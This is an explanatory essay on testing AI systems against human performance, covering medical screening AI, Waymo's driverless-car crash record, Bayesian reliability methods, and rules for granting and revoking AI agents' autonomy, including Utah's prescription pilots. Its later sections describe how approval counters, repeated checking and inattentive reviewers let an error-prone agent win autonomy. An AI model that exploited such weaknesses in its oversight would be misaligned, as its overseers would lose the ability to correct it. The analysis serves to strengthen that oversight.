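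The Bayesian rule for choosing which doctors to replace with an algorithm replaced 51.2% of those who had worked only in township clinics, but 39.8% of those who had worked only in county hospitals. An algorithm that matches the national average could therefore improve care in the clinics and worsen it in the hospitals. For the same reason, an insurer that plans to use its agent only at night should compare it with the staff who work at night.

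Sometimes the alternative to an AI examination is no examination. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes checked on schedule, according to Abràmoff and colleagues. If ophthalmologists catch 73% of cases among the half they see, they find about 37% of all cases, so even a mediocre AI would do more good if it examined everybody. But the AI has to reach those people. IDx-DR's manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, several of whom work for the competitor that makes AEYE-DS, estimate that the first two autonomous systems account for less than 0.1% of US screenings.

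Human performance can also be too low a standard. Feng and colleagues' algorithm improved on the doctors, but the combined system still failed to flag two-thirds of abnormal births. Outperforming people who predict poorly justifies replacing them only if someone has to make the prediction anyway.

Trials should also weight errors by severity. IDx-DR missed 25 people with more than mild disease, but it caught all 16 with the most advanced form and 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed an immediate threat to sight. A doctor with the same sensitivity who missed severe cases as often as moderate ones would be much more dangerous.

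### When one system replaces many people

Suppose 100 handlers and one agent each get 3% of claims wrong, and 3% of policies contain an unusual clause. If the agent's only fault is that it always misreads this clause, everyone with such a policy gets a wrong decision, and appealing to the same agent won't correct it. If three of the 100 handlers misread the clause, only 3% of those customers get a wrong decision, and a customer who appeals will probably reach a handler who reads it correctly.

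Concentrated errors are easier to correct because a single change fixes them everywhere, whereas retraining three handlers first requires finding out which three are making the error. But disagreement among handlers is a warning sign, while the agent's mistake can look like a consistent policy until somebody checks the clause.

A single system can also get worse everywhere at once. When the British researchers ran Google's AI at 12 live sites, the scans differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset its threshold. Because a trial with 100 doctors samples 100 ways of making the decision, one doctor's error barely changes the average. A trial of an AI tests only one version under one set of conditions, so its result may not hold after a software update or with a new scanner.

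An AI system that will decide most of the cases should therefore be non-inferior to human decision-makers both on average and in each large or vulnerable group of cases, such as the women in AITIC who had tomosynthesis.

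## Road records of driverless cars

Driverless taxis offer the fullest record so far of AI systems acting without human override. Waymo, the taxi company owned by Alphabet, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles through June 2026 with nobody at the wheel, and it publishes their crash figures. Each mile counts as a trial, and each crash of a given severity counts as an error. The cars can request information from remote staff in confusing situations, so the record measures the cars and the staff together.

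### 275 million miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers do. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, or 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. At 95% confidence, the formula for a test with no errors gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

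A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet with half the human death rate would have a 22% chance. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's method would require about 5 billion miles to show that they are safer at all. About 43 people would die over that distance, compared with 54 if humans drove, and the cars would still have only a 50% chance of passing the test.

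Two 1993 papers, one by Ricky Butler and George Finelli and the other by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, had concluded that testing alone cannot show the very low failure rates that some systems need. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years for one aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini also gave a Bayesian version of the argument. An assessor who knows almost nothing about a system beforehand and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing.

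Safety is easier to test statistically in driving than in aviation because people die on the roads fairly often. At 25 miles an hour, the death rate with human drivers is about one per 3.7 million hours, roughly 270 times aviation's limit. A single test vehicle could never cover the distance needed, but a large fleet can do so in a few years.

### What Waymo's miles show

Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from its published percentages and differences. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, which is the events-per-mile counterpart of the exact binomial method, and don't include uncertainty in the human figures.

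| Crash outcome | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Three serious crashes are enough for a firm conclusion because human drivers would have had many more over the same distance. At the human rate of about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, 14 million miles without one would have been enough to show that the cars have a lower rate.

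Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistical comparison. The upper bound depends on how many of the three serious crashes were fatal:

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Upper bound at 95% confidence, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 2.86 |

Even with no fatal crashes, the bound would be just above Kalra and Paddock's human figure of 1.09. Judging by the March total in Quartz (2026), the fleet covered roughly 50 million miles between March and June, so it probably passed 275 million in early July. Passing that total would still be weak evidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers, because the figure of 1.09 covers all American roads, including the freeways and country roads that Waymo's data exclude, and the death rate on city streets may be different.

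The units differ too. Kalra and Paddock count deaths per mile, whereas Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes. For ordinary crashes, counting vehicles instead of crashes gives a much higher rate. In 2022, according to Waymo, the United States had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a driverless fleet's rate of crashed vehicles with the national rate of crashes would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

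Other evidence suggests that the cars also reduce deaths. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because the simulation only tests how the software handles mistakes that humans make, it can't reveal fatal mistakes that only the software would make.

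### Which drivers and which streets

The human figures come from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figures, because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%.

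These choices have a large effect on the results for individual cities:

| City | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |

Waymo's cars have a slightly higher injury-crash rate in San Francisco than in Phoenix. Their reduction in crashes relative to human drivers looks much larger in San Francisco because the human benchmark there is more than three times as high. Measured against Phoenix's benchmark, the San Francisco reduction would be 66%.

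The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The institute's researchers read the reports that companies must file on their self-driving cars and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They judged that 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes qualified, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. Allowing only for chance in that count, the interval for the reduction is about 59% to 75%. Injury crashes were 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

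The institute's results by city are less favourable. Police-reportable crashes were only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. These results do not contradict Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco, which counts only crashes with injuries and covers a longer period. But a city official who wants fewer collisions of every kind can expect a smaller reduction than the one for injury crashes.

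Waymo's injury record would be consistent with no improvement over the average driver only if the benchmark were almost five times too high, and none of the known problems with the data could cause an error near that size. It is harder to say whether the average driver is the right standard, because that average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles drunk people drive. There are also no public data for taxi drivers, whom its cars most directly replace.

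In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer cars explain little of the difference. Taxis between passengers have nobody inside to hurt, but that doesn't explain the difference either. Their airbags still deploy in a crash, and the reduction in airbag crashes was as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

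The comparison with human drivers does not match all driving conditions. Crash rates rise late at night, but the human mileage data don't record the time of day. Waymo's cities have no appreciable snow, and Quartz reports that some analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The record therefore supports a claim only about those roads, and it covers only Waymo. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox but could not calculate a rate for either, because neither company published its mileage.

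### Which crashes remain

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, divides crashes into 11 types. In the latest data, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while humans would have had 404. But they had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, while humans would have had 169, a reduction of only 48%. Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

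A car can do little to avoid being hit from behind, so these crashes may be the part of the risk that better software can't easily remove. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault in its crashes. Understanding AI examined 45 of the most serious ones over several months and found that the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened when a front wheel came off in Austin. No test of the driving software would have found the wheel problem, but a road record includes it because it covers the whole vehicle.

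Counting every crash regardless of fault is the right way to measure how many people get hurt. The mix of crash types matters for predicting performance elsewhere, because Waymo's average reduction would be smaller in a city where rear-end collisions made up more of the total.

### Failures without a crash

A fleet can also fail without crashing. For example, several driverless taxis might ignore police officers' signals and enter a stretch of freeway closed for construction without hitting anything.

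Waymo's crash rates could not predict this incident because they cover only surface streets. The company says its freeway mileage is still too limited to include. Even if the rates covered freeways, the incident would not count as an error, because there was no collision. A regulator who wants driverless cars to obey closures and police officers has to define disobeying them as a separate failure, set a tolerated rate for it and count how often it happens.

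The cars' miles would not be independent trials either, since the same software would have made the same mistake in each car.

### Counting what engineers already know

Kalra and Paddock's calculation treats the first test mile as if nobody knew anything about the car. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use earlier evidence through conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution, and the prior for the new contrast dye showed how such a distribution can contain strong assumptions that nobody intended. The conservative method asks the assessor for only a partial belief and assumes the worst about the rest. Their main example has four steps:

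1. State the partial belief. Before road testing, the assessor is 90% sure that the car's death rate is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, a hundredth of the human rate. Simulations could support this, as could checks on a simple backup system that only has to bring the car to a safe stop.
2. Find the worst prior that fits the belief. It puts the whole 90% at exactly 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, the highest rate that the belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. A higher rate might seem more pessimistic, but a very dangerous car would soon kill someone, so miles without a death would quickly rule it out.
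3. Update the odds. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is at least as safe as people. After n miles without a death, the odds are 9 × e^(1.079 × 10⁻⁸ × n), where 1.079 × 10⁻⁸ is the difference between the two rates.
4. Solve for the distance. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so n = ln(19/9) / (1.079 × 10⁻⁸), or about 69 million miles.

Starting from this belief therefore reduces the required distance by 206 million miles, from 275 million to 69 million. However, Kalra and Paddock's 95% is a confidence level, while Zhao and colleagues' 95% is the probability that the car is safe enough, for someone who accepts the initial belief.

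The saving depends almost entirely on how sure the assessor is at the start:

| Belief before road testing | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 90% sure the car is 100 times safer than people | 69 million |
| 90% sure it is 20 times safer | 72 million |
| 80% sure it is 100 times safer | 144 million |
| 10% sure it is 100 times safer | 476 million |

The first and last rows come from Zhao and colleagues, and the others use their formula. An assessor who starts less than about 50% sure needs more miles than Kalra and Paddock require. The safety goal hardly affects the distance, so a company gains much more by raising an assessor's starting confidence from 80% to 90% than by claiming that its car is 100 times safer instead of 20. That confidence is also the hardest number to check. To set it, Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way,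 that later proved free of safety faults.

With the 90% belief, a single death raises the required distance from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles. The ordinary upper bound requires only 435 million miles with one death.

The reason is the minimum death rate that Zhao and colleagues assume. They set it at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile because tyres and engines sometimes fail. The worst prior now puts the whole 90% at this minimum, where a death is almost impossible, so the death looks like strong evidence that the car belongs to the dangerous 10%. If the assessor could justify a minimum of 10⁻¹¹, perhaps from records of mechanical failures, the distance would fall to about 710 million miles. Assessors should therefore settle the minimum before testing, even though it has no effect until somebody dies.

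### When miles are not independent

The calculations so far assume that what happens in one mile has no effect on the next. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) allow the assessor to doubt this assumption. Their model adds the chance that a failure in one mile is followed by a failure in the next. If this chance is higher than the ordinary failure rate, failures cluster, as they might when a car enters conditions it handles badly.

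In the extreme case, outcomes are perfectly correlated and the car fails on every mile or on none, so a car with an unacceptable death rate could have a clean record of any length. Salako and Zhao describe more realistic versions of this problem, in which the test conditions happen to be easy or whoever checks the results misses failures.

Suppose the assessor in the 69-million-mile example also gives a small probability d to the possibility that the car is unacceptable and its miles are perfectly correlated. After n miles without a death, the probability that the car is safe enough is approximately:

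0.9e^(−εn) / (0.9e^(−εn) + (0.1 − d)e^(−pn) + d)

Here ε is the target rate of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ and p is the human rate. If d is 1%, the distance needed to reach a probability of 95% rises from 69 million to about 82 million miles. If d is 5%, the probability can't reach 95% however far the cars drive, because it can't exceed 0.9/0.95, or 94.7%.

More miles without a death can lower the assessor's confidence. A car that exactly meets the target would have about one death every 9 billion miles, so a much longer record without a death starts to look suspicious. With d at 1%, the probability peaks at almost 99% and falls below 95% after about 14 billion miles. No fleet has driven close to that distance, so the ceiling is the practical problem for driverless cars.

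The decline can start much sooner in systems with weaker targets. In another of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the tests are independent, there is a 99% probability that the failure rate is below 0.0047%. If an assessor assigns just a 0.35% probability to the tests being positively correlated, the 99% bound rises to 10%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) assesses a nuclear plant's protection system and likewise finds that assuming independence can make the results extremely optimistic.

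A few isolated failures can make later successes count for more, because they show that the outcomes are not perfectly correlated and that the checks can detect a failure. However, the assessor then needs many more successes. Waymo's 183 injury crashes provide this evidence for injuries, since they rule out that the streets are too easy for any such crash to happen or that the reports miss them all.

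### Logs that leave out the type of failure

A record that counts failures without describing them can also mislead. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that checks each manoeuvre a car plans and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a miss).

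Whether the log separates the two types of failure can matter only after the monitor has failed. Suppose it has failed once, and the assessor has assumed only a minimum for the total failure rate. If the log doesn't give the type of failure, a finite number of further successes restores 95% confidence. If the log shows that the failure was a false alarm, confidence drops to zero and never recovers.

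The detailed log gives the worse result because the partial belief leaves open the possibility that every good monitor fails only through misses. Under the worst prior, a false alarm then proves that the monitor isn't good. An assessor can avoid this by setting a separate minimum for each type of failure, which makes the required number finite again. The drop to zero reflects the incomplete belief more than the monitor's quality. Still, the comparison shows that a cautious method can be less cautious than it appears when applied to a coarse log.

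Sorting the failures into types is also difficult. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the log doesn't show whether there would have been one otherwise. Engineers have to simulate what the car would have done, and the answer depends on the simulation. Bail decisions leave a similar gap, because when a defendant is jailed for not posting bail, the records don't show what they would have done if released.

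Waymo's crash record has gaps because the company identifies serious injuries from police reports, which it has to request, and marks a case as unknown if the report hasn't arrived by publication. The count of three serious crashes could therefore rise. Two more would lower the estimated reduction from 95% to 91%.

### Whether old miles count after a software change

Waymo combines miles from every version of its software because smaller groups would give less precise results. Recent versions count for more because the fleet has grown, but the 82% figure is still an average that includes older versions of the cars. In July 2026 Waymo announced that it was preparing to drive without a human specialist in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, and adapting its system to a new Hyundai vehicle. Someone has to decide how far results from the earlier miles apply to those cities and that vehicle.

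Zhao and colleagues extend their method to this problem by asking how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to meet the standard in their main example. The new version then needs the following:

| Belief that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
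| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The same numbers apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city and the belief in question is that the new streets are no more dangerous. Even 1% doubt about that belief requires more than a quarter as much testing as the original test.

The last row requires more miles than the 69 million needed to test the new version from scratch because it starts from a weaker claim. The 69 million figure was based on a 90% belief that the new version itself was 100 times safer than people. Here the assessor has said only that it is probably no worse than its predecessor. An assessor who holds both beliefs should use both in the calculation.

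A very long clean record for the old version can eventually mean that the new version needs more miles of its own. If the assessor has any doubt about the update, billions of miles without a death make it more plausible that the old version was exceptionally safe and that the new one is not.

Companies often point to steady improvement over many updates, usually measured by disengagements, when a test car hands control to its safety driver or the driver takes over. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) used 51 months of Waymo's reports to forecast its future disengagements. Such forecasts help a company plan its testing, but in the later paper Zhao and colleagues warn against using them to decide whether a car is safe. Safety drivers sometimes take over needlessly and sometimes miss a danger, and they may become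 less alert as the car improves. A downward trend over 20 updates also doesn't guarantee that the 21st, the version now on the road, is an improvement.

### California's 50,000 miles

California's 2026 rules require a company to drive 50,000 test miles in each phase before moving to the next. If a car completes them without a given type of event, the 95% upper bound on that event's rate is 3/50,000, or about one per 16,700 miles.

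On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have about one injury crash per 265,000 miles. The bound therefore excludes only cars with at least 16 times that rate. A car with ten times the human rate would complete 50,000 miles without an injury crash 15% of the time. For deaths, the bound is about 5,500 times the human rate. The mileage can reveal frequent faults, such as stopping in traffic every few thousand miles, but it provides almost no evidence about serious harm.

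California also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough for the conditions in which it will drive. For rare harms, the safety case has to provide nearly all the assurance. If a regulator were 90% sure after reading it that a car was 100 times safer than human drivers, another 50,000 miles without a death would raise the probability that the car is at least as safe as human drivers from 90% to 90.005%.

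## Extending autonomy as a reviewed record accumulates

Allianz could deploy its claims agent with a person approving every decision, and drop the approvals once the record looks good enough, instead of running a separate test. The cases would then be real claims, and the insurer would already be paying for the reviews.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) describes software that gives more autonomy to AI agents that run commands on a computer as their actions are approved. The software counts consecutive approvals separately for each kind of action on each resource, and a rejection resets that count to zero. By default, after ten approvals in a row, the agent can take that kind of action on that resource without asking. An agent might therefore be free to write documentation in a code repository but still need permission to change the program itself.

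### What a clean run rules out

After ten approvals in a row, an agent's error rate could still be as high as 25.9% at 95% confidence, compared with about 1.2% after 250. Taneja and Weber propose replacing the flat rule of ten with a required number of clean approvals in a row that depends on the tolerated error rate. They would allow 10% for reading files and writing documentation, 5% for ordinary commands and 2% for changes to important code. The last column of their table gives the average number of reviewed actions an agent would take to reach the required run if its error rate were exactly at the limit.

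| Tolerated error rate | Clean approvals in a row | Average reviewed actions to get there |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 202 |
| 5% | 59 | 392 |
| 2% | 149 | 965 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 3,807 |

Actions such as deleting data or reading passwords would always need approval, however clean the system's record, because mistakes with them can't be undone. The software already enforces that rule for 13 of its 33 kinds of action, but it still uses a threshold of ten approvals for the other 20.

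Taneja and Weber present the last column as the burden of earning autonomy, but the column also shows a weakness in the counter. An agent with a 5% error rate should almost never pass a 5% standard, but the counter restarts after every rejection, so the agent is certain to pass eventually. An agent that is wrong a quarter of the time gets ten approvals in a row after an average of only 67 actions. The 95% confidence level applies to one run chosen in advance, not to the best run in a long history.

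People who have to approve everything tend to stop reading the requests or switch the control off, which is a practical reason to remove approvals where possible. In one of Taneja and Weber's experiments, an agent installing 53 add-ons caused 3.2 interruptions per add-on. Letting ordinary commands through without approval would have cut this to 0.5.

### The record includes the reviewer

A record made under review measures the combined performance of the agent and the reviewer whom the organisation plans to remove. Suppose the claims agent gets 5% of claims wrong and the reviewer catches nine in ten of these errors. Customers then receive wrong decisions on 0.5% of claims. If Allianz takes this as the agent's error rate and drops the review, wrong decisions reaching customers will increase tenfold, to 5% of claims.

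Counting rejections instead of bad outcomes helps because a rejection shows that the agent made a mistake even if no customer was harmed. But 59 approvals in a row guarantee 59 correct decisions only if the reviewer catches every error. After 250 approvals in a row, the upper bound on the rejection rate is 1.2%, and the bound on the agent's error rate is 2.4% if the reviewer catches half of all errors or 12% if the reviewer catches a tenth. The approval record doesn't show how many errors the reviewer misses, and Taneja and Weber say they know of no way to close the gap between the rejection rate and the error rate from the record alone.

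Reviewers can also improve an agent's later work. If a person corrects the second step of a ten-step task, the agent does the remaining eight from a better position than it would have reached by itself. Even a complete log of corrections can't show how those eight steps would have gone without that correction.

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, addresses the related danger that few corrections may mean the reviewer is inattentive. Its framework grants an agent permission separately for each skill, in stages. The agent first observes, then drafts work in isolation, then proposes actions for approval, and finally acts alone under monitoring. After the observation stage, moving up requires a low correction rate, improvement compared with three review periods earlier, a good score from a quality checker if there is a reliable one,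 and a person's explicit authorisation.

Requiring an agent's correction rate to fall does little to screen out bad agents. With 100 outputs in each period, an agent whose underlying rate stays at 5% will appear to improve by chance more than 40% of the time. An agent that never needed correcting would fail the requirement, because its rate cannot drop below zero.

Weber and Taneja's remedy for inattention is more useful. They recommend monitoring how engaged reviewers are and, like Hsu and colleagues, occasionally planting errors for them to find. Suppose a claims reviewer catches 45 of 50 planted errors and approves 250 real decisions in a row. The 97.5% upper bounds on the miss rate and the rejection rate are 21.8% and 1.46%. If the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, the agent's error rate is at most 1.46% / (1 − 0.218), or about 1.9%, at 95% confidence. A second reviewer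 could also judge the agent's original proposals without seeing the first reviewer's decisions, which would reveal errors the first reviewer missed.

### Why daily checks let bad agents through

Even with perfect reviewers, an organisation can end review too early if it keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. Suppose Allianz recalculates the exact upper bound after every reviewed claim and drops review as soon as the bound falls below 1%. This has the same effect as extending a test each time the agent fails. An agent with an error rate of exactly 1% has about a 17% chance of passing by claim 1,941, instead of 5%, and is certain to pass eventually if Allianz keeps checking indefinitely.

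The inflation occurs because a lucky streak ends the test, while an unlucky one only prolongs it. Checking once a day instead of after every claim leaves slightly fewer chances for a lucky streak to end the test, but doesn't solve the problem. Allianz could fix the number of claims beforehand and check the results only once, but it would then have to keep reviewing even a plainly excellent or plainly bad agent until the test ended.

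### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, lets the tester check after every case. It compares an unacceptable error rate with an acceptable one, here 2% and 0.5%, and works as follows:

1. Start with an evidence ratio of 1. This is the ratio from Kaur's release rule, and it falls as evidence builds up in the agent's favour.
2. After each correct decision, multiply the ratio by 0.98/0.995, or about 0.985.
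3. After each error, multiply it by 0.02/0.005, or 4.
4. Drop the review if the ratio falls to 1/20. Reject the agent if it rises to 20. Otherwise, review another claim.

With these limits, an agent with a 2% error rate has at most a 5% chance of passing, and an agent with a 0.5% rate has at most a 5% chance of being rejected. Here is one possible record, with a single error on claim 101:

| Claims reviewed | Errors so far | Evidence ratio | Decision |
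|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.22 | Continue |
| 101 | 1 | 0.88 | Continue |
| 200 | 1 | 0.19 | Continue |
| 290 | 1 | 0.0496 | Drop the review |

Without the error, the agent would have passed after 198 claims. Each error means the agent needs about 91 more correct decisions to pass. Three errors in the first 79 claims would have led to rejection.

The sequential test takes an average of about 340 claims if the agent's error rate is 0.5% and 250 if it is 2%. A test of fixed size with the same two 5% limits needs more than 500. The sequential test takes longest, roughly 500 claims on average, when the agent's error rate is near 1.1%, because the evidence then favours neither rate. SCALE, a procedure by Ham and colleagues for mixing AI and human labels, uses the same logic.

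Wald's test suits an organisation that reviews every case anyway, because reaching a decision after fewer claims means paying for fewer reviews. The organisation still has to choose both error rates and both limits before it reviews the first claim.

### Tests that remain valid whenever they stop

Newer methods based on e-processes don't require a stopping plan. An e-process is a running score that starts at 1. If the null hypothesis is true, the score's expected value is at most 1 whenever the tester decides to stop.

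One way to build such a score is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the agent is better than the 2% standard. After each correct decision, the gambler's money is multiplied by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015. After each error, it is multiplied by 0.25. If the true error rate is 2%, the average multiplier is:

0.98 × (0.995/0.98) + 0.02 × 0.25 = 1

The bets are then exactly fair, and at any higher error rate the gambler loses money on average. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that someone making fair or losing bets of this kind has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. Allianz can therefore check the total as often as it likes and drop the review once the total reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of false acceptance.

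These particular bets are the reciprocal of Wald's evidence ratio, so reaching $20 also takes 198 clean claims, but Allianz needs no lower limit or end date. It can pause for a month, continue after a disappointing start, or change the size of future bets in response to earlier results, as long as it doesn't change a bet after seeing the claim. The guarantee also holds if the agent's error rate varies from claim to claim, provided it never falls below 2%.

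A gambler who bets everything on a perfect record reaches $20 after only 149 clean claims, the same number a fixed test requires, but loses it all at the first error. Taneja and Weber's counter amounts to giving this gambler a new dollar after every loss.

An e-process could replace that counter without discarding the agent's history. With a 5% standard and bets designed for a 1% error rate, an agent passes after 73 clean approvals, and each rejection adds about 39 to the approvals it needs. An agent with a true error rate of 1% needs about 120 reviewed actions on average to pass, compared with 81 under the reset rule. But an agent with a 5% error rate has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, whereas under the reset rule it always passes eventually.

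These guarantees apply to one agent doing one kind of work. Taneja and Weber point out that their rule does not correct for testing many permissions at once. With 100 permissions, a Bonferroni correction would raise the target for each from $20 to $2,000. Neither sequential method corrects for errors that reviewers miss, so the planted checks are still necessary.

### Taking autonomy back

An agent that passes may later get worse because the claims, the software or the model behind it has changed. The evidence ratio can also detect this if it is never allowed to fall below 1, as in E. S. Page's cumulative sum method, published in 1954. Without that floor, 10,000 claims at a 0.5% error rate would push Allianz's ratio so low that a rise to 2% would go unnoticed for over 6,000 more claims. Each error still multiplies the ratio by 4 and each correct decision by about 0.985, and review resumes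 when the ratio reaches an alarm level.

The alarm level determines how often the method raises a false alarm and how quickly it detects a sudden rise from 0.5% to 2%:

| Alarm level | Average claims between false alarms | Average checked claims to detect the rise | Total claims if people check one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,600 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 19,000 | 330 | 3,300 |
| 1,000 | 200,000 | 510 | 5,100 |

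The second and third columns count only checked claims. If the agent handled 1,000 claims a month and people checked them all, an alarm level of 100 would detect the rise in about ten days and give a false alarm about every 19 months. But when an agent acts without human override, nobody reviews most of its claims. If people check one in ten at random, detection takes more than three months, and the agent makes about 66 errors before then instead of 16 or 17.

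Under Weber and Taneja's framework, an AI system loses its autonomy automatically when its correction rate gets too high, and only a person can restore it. Making autonomy easier to lose than to gain is sensible, because unnecessary review usually does less harm than a run of bad decisions. However, people at the final stage intervene only in exceptional cases, so the correction rate could stay low because nobody is checking the decisions. For the trigger to work, reviewers need to keep checking a random sample of cases.

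### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has been testing a staged approach since January 2026 with an AI system from Doctronic that renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system asks patients about side effects, other medicines and changes in their health, then either recommends a renewal or refers them to a physician. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has three phases. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every decision before the prescription goes out. For the next 1,000, they review every decision afterwards. They then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Doctronic must report how often physicians agree with the AI, but the draft sets no minimum rate.

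Even with no disagreements, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 1.2% after the first 250 patients and 0.24% after all 1,250. These limits apply to the average across about 190 drugs, including five that prevent blood clots, for which mistakes can be especially dangerous. If patients were spread evenly across the drugs, only six or seven of the first 250 would be taking one of those five. Even if seven such cases produced no disagreements, the rate for those drugs could be as high as 35%. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported a plan to review 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would be a much better test, but the agreement requires only 250 patients overall.

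About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Since a physician had to authorise every renewal, this safety record reflects the AI and the physicians together. How often physicians agreed with the AI is better evidence about the AI alone. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, so not every disagreement was an error by the AI.

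Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also reports that 97% of recommendations were appropriate, counting a recommendation as appropriate if either of two physicians accepted it. The second physician saw only cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the figure. Two physicians who each accepted 91% of renewals at random would produce a figure of 99%. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has since begun an independent evaluation. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase.

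A second Utah pilot, in which the company Legion renews psychiatric medicines, does have pass marks, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy:

| | Reviewed before sending | Reviewed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 250 | 1,000 |
| Required agreement | Over 98% | Over 99% |
| Most disagreements allowed | 4 | 9 |
| Upper bound after a bare pass, at 95% confidence | 3.6% | 1.6% |
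| Chance of passing with a true disagreement rate of 2% (first stage) or 1% (second) | 44% | 46% |

Legion's pass marks apply to the observed agreement rate and leave no margin for chance. To show with 95% confidence that the true disagreement rate is below 2% in the first stage and below 1% in the second, the state could allow at most one disagreement in the first stage and four in the second.

Stricter marks might be impossible to meet, though, because physicians also disagree with each other. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for its medical board, reviewers agree with Doctronic's AI as often as they agree among themselves. If two physicians agree on about 91% of renewals, a physician in the AI's place would average 22 or 23 disagreements in 250 requests and have almost no chance of meeting Legion's first mark. Agreement may be higher for Legion's narrower list of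 medicines, but the state should measure it before deciding how to interpret 98% agreement. The state could also set the limit on errors alone, with a panel of physicians deciding which disagreements count as errors.

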